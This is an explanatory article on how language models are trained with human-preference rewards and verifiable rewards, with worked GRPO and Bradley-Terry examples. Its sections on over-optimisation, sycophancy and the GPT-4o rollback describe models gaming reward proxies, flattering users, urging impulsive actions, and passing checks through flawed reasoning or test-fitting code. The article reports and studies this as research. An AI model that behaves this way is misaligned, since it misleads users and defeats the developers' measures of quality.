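# Human preference feedback and verifiable rewards in language-model training, and how they are combined

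## How reinforcement learning uses a reward to train a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this further training, called post-training, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, each response receives a score called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely.

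The two main sources of reward are human preferences and automatic checks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, trained on human judgments to predict which responses people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on whether a response passes an automatic check, such as a comparison of its final answer with a known one. People can state a preference about almost any response, but their judgments vary and the model only approximates them. Automatic checks are more consistent, but many tasks have none, and a response can pass despite flaws the check doesn't test for. Developers have therefore looked for ways to use both.

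### From predicting text to earning reward

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to give more probability to each token that actually comes next in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026) shows this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

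Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. The model trains on example responses, still by predicting the next token, and learns the form of a helpful answer. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on about 13,000 prompts with responses written by hired labelers (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

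Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own responses instead of on example responses. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The training software draws a prompt from a dataset, samples one or more responses from the policy (each sample is a rollout), obtains a reward for each, and uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters. In a video game, the classic setting for reinforcement learning, an agent takes many actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. In the standard setup for language models, the whole response counts as one action and earns one reward at the end. Nobody has to write an ideal response beforehand, and poor rollouts are also useful because the update can make them less likely.

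### One objective, two rewards

RLHF and RLVR share an objective. For a prompt *x* and a response *y*, training seeks the policy π that maximises, on average over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures this drift. It is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero if the two models assign every response the same probability. A response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes log 2, or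 about 0.69. The coefficient β scales the penalty, so at β = 0.05 that response loses about 0.035 of reward. The software usually credits the reward at the end of the response and spreads the penalty over its tokens, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

The two methods compute *r* differently, but in both the optimiser receives one number per response and works the same way. In RLHF, *r* is the output of a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Developers fit it using the Bradley-Terry assumption that the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. In RLVR, *r* comes from a verifier, which gives a fixed amount for a pass and nothing for a fail. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) kept the RLHF objective, including the penalty, but replaced the reward model with a verification function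 that gave 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It also used the same optimisation algorithm for both kinds of reward, with most settings unchanged.

The objective has a known solution, which shows what each reward can change. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

so that training, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a pass earns 1, and β is 0.5. The odds of a correct answer then rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the share of correct answers goes from 20% to about 65%. At β = 0.1 it would be nearly 100%. In both cases any two correct responses keep the proportions they had in the reference model, because they earn the same reward. A muddled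 correct solution gains as much as a clear one. A reward model can separate the two, if its scores are right.

The original reason for penalising movement away from the starting model is that a reward model is a fitted approximation, so a policy that maximises its output without restraint may find responses that score well only because the reward model misjudges them. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit this. The case for the penalty is weaker with a verifier, and practice differs. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the penalised objective as the standard one for RLVR but sets the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero, and according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) many implementations do the same. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns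 to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

The evidence for dropping the penalty covers a narrower range of tasks than the practice does. *DAPO* measured its success on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that result does not show whether the model kept its other abilities. Lambert and colleagues tested a wide range of skills and found that average scores typically fell as a lower β let the policy drift further, even though the reward came from a verifier. One set of their runs showed the opposite. The penalty may therefore protect abilities that the reward does not measure, even when the reward is accurate.

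### GRPO, worked through with four rollouts

A correct answer should be reinforced strongly if the policy almost never solves the problem, but it adds no new information if the policy already solves it every time. The reward is 1 in both cases, so optimisers work with an advantage, the amount by which a rollout did better or worse than some baseline.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind both InstructGPT and Tülu 3, gets its baseline from a value model, an additional network that predicts the reward to expect. This network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train, because the reward arrives only at the last token while the network has to make a prediction at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, removed it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several rollouts for the same prompt and uses their average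 reward as the baseline. The advantage of rollout *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of rollouts in the group.

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77, and the policy produces four rollouts. The first ends in 77 and the other three end in wrong numbers, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

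The mean is 0.25. The first rollout lies 0.75 above it and each of the others 0.25 below. The squared differences are 0.5625 and three times 0.0625, which add up to 0.75; divided by four they give a variance of 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The advantages are therefore 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 for the correct rollout and −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. (This is the form of the standard deviation that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes out. Software that divides by three instead of four gets +1.5 and −0.5.)

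Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage, so the update raises the probability of every token in the correct solution and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. This can make a sound first step less likely because a later step was wrong, or a careless step more likely because the solution still reached the correct answer. These errors should partly cancel over many prompts and rollouts, because steps that tend to lead to correct answers appear more often in rewarded rollouts. GRPO also uses clipping, a method from PPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, the update stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012.

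| Rewards of the four rollouts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no update |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | no update |

Because the formula subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the scale of the reward does not affect the advantages. *DAPO* gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and its advantages for one success in four would still be +1.73 and −0.58. The division can also enlarge trivial differences in reward, which a learned reward model can easily produce but a verifier with only two outcomes cannot. If a reward model scored four rollouts 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.29, the advantages would be about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the top rollout would be reinforced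 nearly as strongly as the only correct answer in a group of four.

The last two rows of the table show the main weakness of GRPO with pass/fail rewards. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. (If β is above zero, the penalty still pulls the policy toward the reference model.) How often this happens depends on the difficulty of the prompt and the size of the group. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all four rollouts in about 81% of groups. This falls to 44% with 16 rollouts, the number used in both *DAPO* and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and to about 4% with the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*, which requires sampling sixteen times as many rollouts as a group of four. Easy prompts cause the same problem when every rollout is correct. *DAPO* found that the number of such prompts kept growing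 during training, leaving fewer useful prompts in each batch. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) stresses the loss among difficult prompts, where the most informative ones go underused.

*DAPO* handles uniform groups with a filter called dynamic sampling, which discards every prompt whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding the filter as the last of several changes raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, though the gain may depend on the earlier changes. The filter was less successful in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025). With groups of eight, accuracy peaked around step 75, after which runs with the filter improved less than runs without it, and the extra sampling made each step require more computation. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct responses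 and leave only inferior ones to compare. *DAPO* describes a filter that drops whole prompts, not single responses, so the two papers may not have tested quite the same thing. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) still builds on dynamic sampling. The filter keeps the batch full, but the policy still learns nothing from a prompt on which every rollout fails, which is one reason to want a reward that distinguishes between failures.

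### How the two terms arose

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (June 2017), Christiano and colleagues used RLHF to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Instead of taking the reward from the environment, as was usual, they fitted a reward to a person's comparisons of short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learned from that reward. Researchers began to apply the idea to language models in 2019, at first for narrow tasks such as summarising text.

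In March 2022, InstructGPT extended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to general instructions. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations and rankings, and labelers preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same method later that year, and RLHF became a standard part of post-training.

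Researchers had been training language models by checking their mathematical answers and running their code for at least two years when *Tülu 3* introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, recalls that the team first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because some tasks can be checked even though they have no single true answer. For example, many different programs can pass the same tests.

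*DeepSeek-R1* followed in January 2025 and made the method famous. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning and trained with GRPO using only rule-based rewards for correctness and format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read, which a correctness check does not detect. The developers' additions for the final DeepSeek-R1 included reward models for helpfulness and safety, also used with GRPO.

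Some later rewards do not fit neatly under either term. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to grade responses. For example, DeepSeek had its model DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses to produce training data for the helpfulness reward. A generative reward model writes out reasoning before it gives its score.

### Three prompts

The prime-number question is well suited to a verifier because a short program can extract the final number from the response and compare it with 77, regardless of the reasoning before it.

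Lambert contrasts this with a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. Good explanations can differ in wording, length and choice of example, and there is no reference answer for deciding which is best. A reward model has to learn from people's preferences how to judge their clarity, completeness and helpfulness.

A request to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, in a way that a beginner can follow, needs a response that is both correct and clear. Comparing final answers doesn't help, because the prompt already states the conclusion. Software can check that every step is valid if someone translates the proof into a formal language. However, a proof that passes this check may be too compressed for a beginner, and a readable proof may contain a gap that a beginner may not notice. A reward for only correctness or only clarity would let the policy neglect the other.

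## What a reward learned from human preferences measures

To get a reward for the opportunity-cost prompt, a developer can sample two explanations from the policy and ask a person which is better. The person might choose the first because it has a concrete example, because it is shorter, or because the second contains a mistake. The developer usually records only the choice, and the reward model has to learn from thousands of such records.

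### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the score *r(x, y)* for response *y* to prompt *x*. In symbols, the Bradley-Terry assumption about two responses A and B is

$$P(y_A\succ y_B\mid x)=\sigma\left(r(x,y_A)-r(x,y_B)\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

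If a person chose response *y_w* and rejected *y_l*, training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$$

Suppose the model scores two responses 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers the first and 1.31 if they prefer the second, in which case training pushes the scores toward the opposite order. If 73 out of 100 people choose the first response, a difference of 1 gives the lowest average loss.

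The score difference is therefore the log-odds of the choice, which measures how consistently people choose one response, not how much better it is. Two responses differ by about 4.6 if 99% of readers choose one because the other contains a small mistake, while two very different essays that divide readers evenly get the same score.

For InstructGPT, labelers ranked several responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the policy improved only in ways that the reward model could score.

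### What the score cannot tell a developer

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12 and 11. The difference is still 1, the predicted chance is still 73%, and the loss does not change. The comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the scale. The added constant can also vary between prompts, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. An explanation of opportunity cost that scores 12 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 2. One network scores every prompt, so the constants are unlikely to be arbitrary in practice, but the loss does not align them.

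Adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt causes no trouble when the optimiser compares only those responses. GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant. But the constant can differ between prompts, so a developer who accepts every response that scores above 5 would be applying a different standard to each prompt.

*UniCreative* (2026), a paper on training models for creative writing, argues that an absolute rating such as 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that comparisons reduce the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others.

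The data also don't record why people preferred one response to another. Suppose people chose the clearer explanation in 900 of 1,000 comparisons, and the clearer explanation was always the longer one. A reward model that measured only length would predict 90% of the choices. It would do about as well on more comparisons from the same source, so testing it on them would not reveal the mistake. An overall preference combines different qualities into one answer, but developers can instead ask separate questions about named qualities.

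The scores also depend on whose preferences were collected. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, not to human values in general. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred its responses to GPT-3's about as often as those who had, so the result did not depend on the individuals hired, but the test did not cover people with very different views.

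### Tasks that need preference feedback

Lambert describes a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One response tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges the stress, then suggests one practice run and some rest. Both contain usable advice, and no program can check which would help more. The same problem arises with tone in general, stories and essays, and judgment calls such as how much detail a worried person needs.

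Requests whose answers are hard to check were already common in the data used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Open-ended generation made up 45.6% of the prompts, brainstorming 11.2% and chat 8.4%. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, which are easier to check, together made up 8%. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3 received worked examples in its prompt. Both preference rates reflect the combined effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

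Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, isolated the second stage. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then trained each with GRPO on about 7,500 real user prompts, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. Their main proposal was to let models reason before answering, but they also trained versions that answered directly, which show the effect of the preference reward alone:

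| Benchmark | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat, −100 to 100) | −10.6 | 33.2 | −0.9 | 28.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 26.8 | 46.7 | 28.8 | 51.0 |
| ArenaHard V2 (chat) | 5.1 | 16.3 | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| CreativeWriting V3 | 75.2 | 84.2 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 26.4 | 24.5 | 21.1 | 24.4 |

Both models improved greatly at chat, but only Llama improved at creative writing. Language models judged the chat and writing benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from preferences the judges share with the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that open reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics with RLVR scored below ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench. This comparison is less controlled because the models differ in more than their reward, but it suggests that skill learned from checkable problems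 does not automatically carry over to conversation.

### How optimisation outruns the reward model

A reward model is most reliable on responses like the ones people compared, but training moves the policy's responses away from those. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to predict falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

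Measuring the effect directly would require people to judge responses throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced these people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised responses against the proxies. They could compute the gold score at any point without human judges.

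They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

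Here β is a fitted constant, not the penalty coefficient of the RLHF objective. The α term describes the initial gain, and the β term describes the damage that accumulates. If α were 1 and β 0.25, for instance, best-of-*n* would peak at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses, and the gain would fall to zero at *d* = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it with *n* up to 60,000.

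Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn this result may depend on their settings.

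Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then selecting for a high proxy score still raises the true reward, on average by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better will keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

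Later work found the same curve in direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods well. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

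Gao and colleagues had no clear law for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The reasoning is based on treating optimisation as selection. The best of *N* draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by an amount that grows as the square root of log *N*. A KL budget of *K* allows selection among roughly *e*^*K* responses, and *M* comparisons give information about at most 2*M* of them. The smaller of these two numbers determines the gain. Moving further from the starting policy than the data support brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

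Under this law, more data helps slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful budget by log 2, or about 0.69. If the gain were strictly proportional to the square root of log *M*, doubling the gain would require increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels had no noise, and about 95% when noise changed a third of them. It fitted clearly better than linear or square-root growth in *M*. Plain logarithmic growth fitted almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest proxy, so the evidence that reward grows slowly with *M* is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.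 The study selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and used no human labels, so the law and its constants have not yet been tested in ordinary RLHF.

### When the preferred answer is agreement

Both sets of experiments define the gold model as correct. But people can prefer a worse answer, and a perfect proxy for their preferences would reproduce that choice. For example, they may prefer a sycophantic answer, which affirms what the user appears to believe even when that belief is false.

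Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which training increases it. They consider prompts that convey a false belief, such as a question followed by a wrong answer that the user tentatively suggests. Let *A* be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. Since the best policy under the penalised objective reweights the reference model's responses by exp(*r*/β), where β is again the penalty coefficient (the reciprocal of the β in their paper), the change in the rate of agreement is exactly

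$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

This is the covariance condition, under which agreement increases if the reference model's agreeing responses have a higher average exponential weight than its other responses. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing response scores 1, every correction scores 0.5, and β is 0.5. The weights are then e² (about 7.39) for agreeing responses and e (about 2.72) for corrections, so agreement rises from 30% to about 54%. If the reference model never agreed with false beliefs, the same scores would change nothing, because there would be no agreeing responses to make more likely.

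When optimisation is weak (β is large), the condition simplifies, and agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than corrections. This mean-gap condition is easier to check, but it can mislead under stronger optimisation. For example, if 90% of agreeing responses score 0, 10% score 3, and all corrections score 0.5, then agreeing responses have the lower mean, 0.3. Training reduces agreement at β = 10 but increases it at β = 1, because the few agreeing responses that score 3 then carry much more weight.

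Shapira and colleagues then trace the mean gap to the people who made the comparisons. Only pairs with one agreeing response and one correction can create it. If human choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and data are unlimited, the gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement in those pairs is positive. The gap can therefore be negative even when people choose agreement most of the time. For example, if people prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, they choose it in 54% of cases overall, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so corrections get the higher average reward.

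To measure how common the problem is, the researchers added a wrong belief to factual questions and instructed a model to write 64 responses agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* sampling made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others. Because the model was told to agree or to correct, its responses may differ from those that a policy would produce without such instructions.

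Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They require that the trained policy agree no more often than the reference model does, and look for the policy closest to ordinary RLHF that satisfies this. The smallest penalty that works for a given prompt is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=1\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid A=0\right]}\right\}$$

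In the example with scores of 1 and 0.5, λ is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreeing and returns the rate to 30%. The penalty does not lower the rate any further, so it does not correct sycophancy already present in the reference model. The researchers also give a version with one penalty for all prompts, because setting a separate coefficient for each would be impractical.

They did not train a model with their penalty, although they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* sampling. To apply the penalty, a developer must recognise both a false belief and an endorsement of it during training. Endorsement can be implicit, as when a response accepts the framing of a question. A policy trained against the penalty may also learn forms of agreement that the detector misses, and the penalty could then become another imperfect proxy.

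### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it conspicuously sycophantic. By 27 April the company had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

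OpenAI explained the failure in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one signal the company uses to teach its models.

The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update had added a new reward signal based on those ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI also reported that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive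 actions.

The ratings were therefore one of several suspected causes. OpenAI did not publish their weight in the reward or a comparison with a version trained without them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

OpenAI's review before launch failed partly because it relied on evidence similar to the training reward. Offline tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which OpenAI judges by measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users who liked being agreed with would have raised both the reward in training and the trial results. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the good user results. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking launches over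 behaviour problems even when user metrics look good.

### Whether the fault lies with people, pairs or the proxy

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from human preferences rather than from a failure of reward modelling. Their theory assumes a reward model with unlimited data, so it shows that biased preferences alone can cause sycophancy. Their experiment measured the scores of existing reward models, which does not settle where the bias came from. The scores could favour agreement because people did or because the models generalised wrongly from the comparisons. They cite an earlier study that supports their conclusion, in which responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after allowing for truthfulness.

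Evidence from live users supports the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in heart reactions. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this prediction and randomly assigned users to them. The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with a moderate weight and by 28% with a high one.

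The proxy thus worked as intended. The model's tone also became more "bubbly", and it scored lower on separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, although the paper's introduction describes both qualities as maintained. Han and colleagues also noticed that heavy optimisation produced repeated endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often left a heart when they ended a conversation warmly, so a policy could get more hearts by saying goodbye.

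This also means that the pairwise format is only partly to blame. Hearts and thumbs are reactions to single responses, and both encouraged pleasing responses over helpful ones. Hearts also clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a high predicted rate of hearts partly reflected the topic, a problem that comparisons avoid. The pairwise format does cause the missing zero point, and it gives labelers no way to report that both responses are bad. Comparisons, hearts and thumbs all fail to record people's reasons.

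Other errors come from the learned proxy. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's choices were consistent and correct by definition, yet optimisation still went wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on human preferences between 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The texts were matched for length and free of grammatical and factual errors, so neither length nor correctness could explain the preferences. Scalar reward models predicted the human choices at close to chance. Models that wrote out reasoning before judging were 30% more accurate, though their accuracy varied widely between genres. Since some models could predict the choices, the labels contained a pattern that the scalar models had not learned.

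More comparisons, larger reward models and fresh labels on the policy's latest responses can reduce errors in predicting people's preferences. But if people reliably prefer flattery, these measures make the reward model better at predicting that preference. Changing who gives the feedback might then help more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, because users with a false belief will tend to favour answers that share it. Heart reactions and thumbs ratings both come from the prompt's writer. Developers could test the conjecture by having users and independent labelers rate the same responses.

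## What counts as a verifiable reward, and what it leaves out

A verifier's reward does not depend on how much people like a response, so flattery does not increase it. But the reward can cover only what a procedure can check.

A reward is verifiable if a fixed procedure can decide whether a response earns it, using only the response and information stored with the prompt. With the usual reward of 1 for a pass,

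$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } V(e(y),\,d_x)=\text{pass}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *e(y)* is the part of the response to check (such as the final answer), *d_x* is the stored information (such as a reference answer), and *V* is the verifier. Some definitions are narrower. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires a deterministic verifier that gives 1 only if the final answer is exactly correct. This definition suits mathematics but not tasks with many acceptable responses, such as programming.

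### Kinds of check

| Check | Stored with the prompt | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| String or numeric match | Reference answer | The extracted answer is the same string or number |
| Symbolic equivalence | Reference expression | The two expressions are equal, even if they look different |
| Unit tests | Inputs and expected outputs | The program is right on those inputs |
| Proof checking | Starting facts, rules and a statement | Every step follows, so the statement holds |
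| Format or instruction constraint | A rule | The response obeys the rule |

A checker must find the model's final answer before comparing it with the reference, so developers usually prompt the model to put the answer in a box or after a phrase such as "The answer is:". If the checker tests for symbolic equivalence, it also accepts *x*(*x* + 1) when the reference is *x*² + *x*.

For code, Lambert gives the example of a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, with tests for *n* = 0, 1 and 10. Usually a program must pass every test to earn the reward. Some developers instead base the reward on the share of tests passed, so a nearly correct program earns more than one that fails most of them.

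A proof checker can establish more than ordinary tests can. One failed test proves a program wrong, but no number of passes proves it right. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) uses small problems in Datalog, a logic language, for which a checker can verify a justification for either "yes" or "no". Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, one rule derives p3 from them, and another derives p4 from p3. A response can prove p4 by listing these steps. If the last rule needed p6 instead of p3, and nothing produced p6, a response could list everything that does follow, and the checker could confirm that the list is complete and lacks p4.

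### Four hard cases

A response to the prime-number question could leave out 2 and 7, count 9 as a prime, and still reach 77, which earns the full reward.

To see how often this matters, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model (the model before RLVR) had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR-trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the RLVR-trained model had one for 4 of 6. Finding one sound solution per problem is a weak test, since most of the other correct answers could still rest on bad reasoning.

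Code tests leave a similar gap. A program that returns 0 and 1 for the first two inputs and 55 for every other input would pass all three Fibonacci tests. The reward is still verifiable, but the tests cover only three inputs, and the developer wanted a function that works for every input. This example doesn't show how often policies exploit such gaps.

Even a perfect verifier can leave out most of what matters. If a prompt asks for a story of exactly 100 words, a program can count the words without error, but a dull or incoherent story of that length gets the same reward as a good one.

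The last case is a verifier that is a language model. Suppose the reference answer is "demand falls" and the response ends with "people want less of it at every price". A string comparison would reject the response, but a language model could recognise that the two agree. Such a verifier still compares the response with a stored reference, unlike an LLM judge that rates a response's quality without one. It meets the definition above if its parameters are frozen and its output is deterministic. However, its verdict comes from learned parameters rather than a rule that people can inspect, so "verifiable" is a weaker guarantee here than it is for arithmetic.

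### Where RLVR works

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same GSM8K problems with different methods. RLVR raised accuracy on unseen GSM8K problems from 83.5% to 86.1%, and on MATH500, a harder set not used in training, from 42.5% to 46.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions to the same problems lowered the two scores to 75.8% and 34.6%. These RLVR gains are much smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on AIME, but the comparison isolates the effect of the training method.

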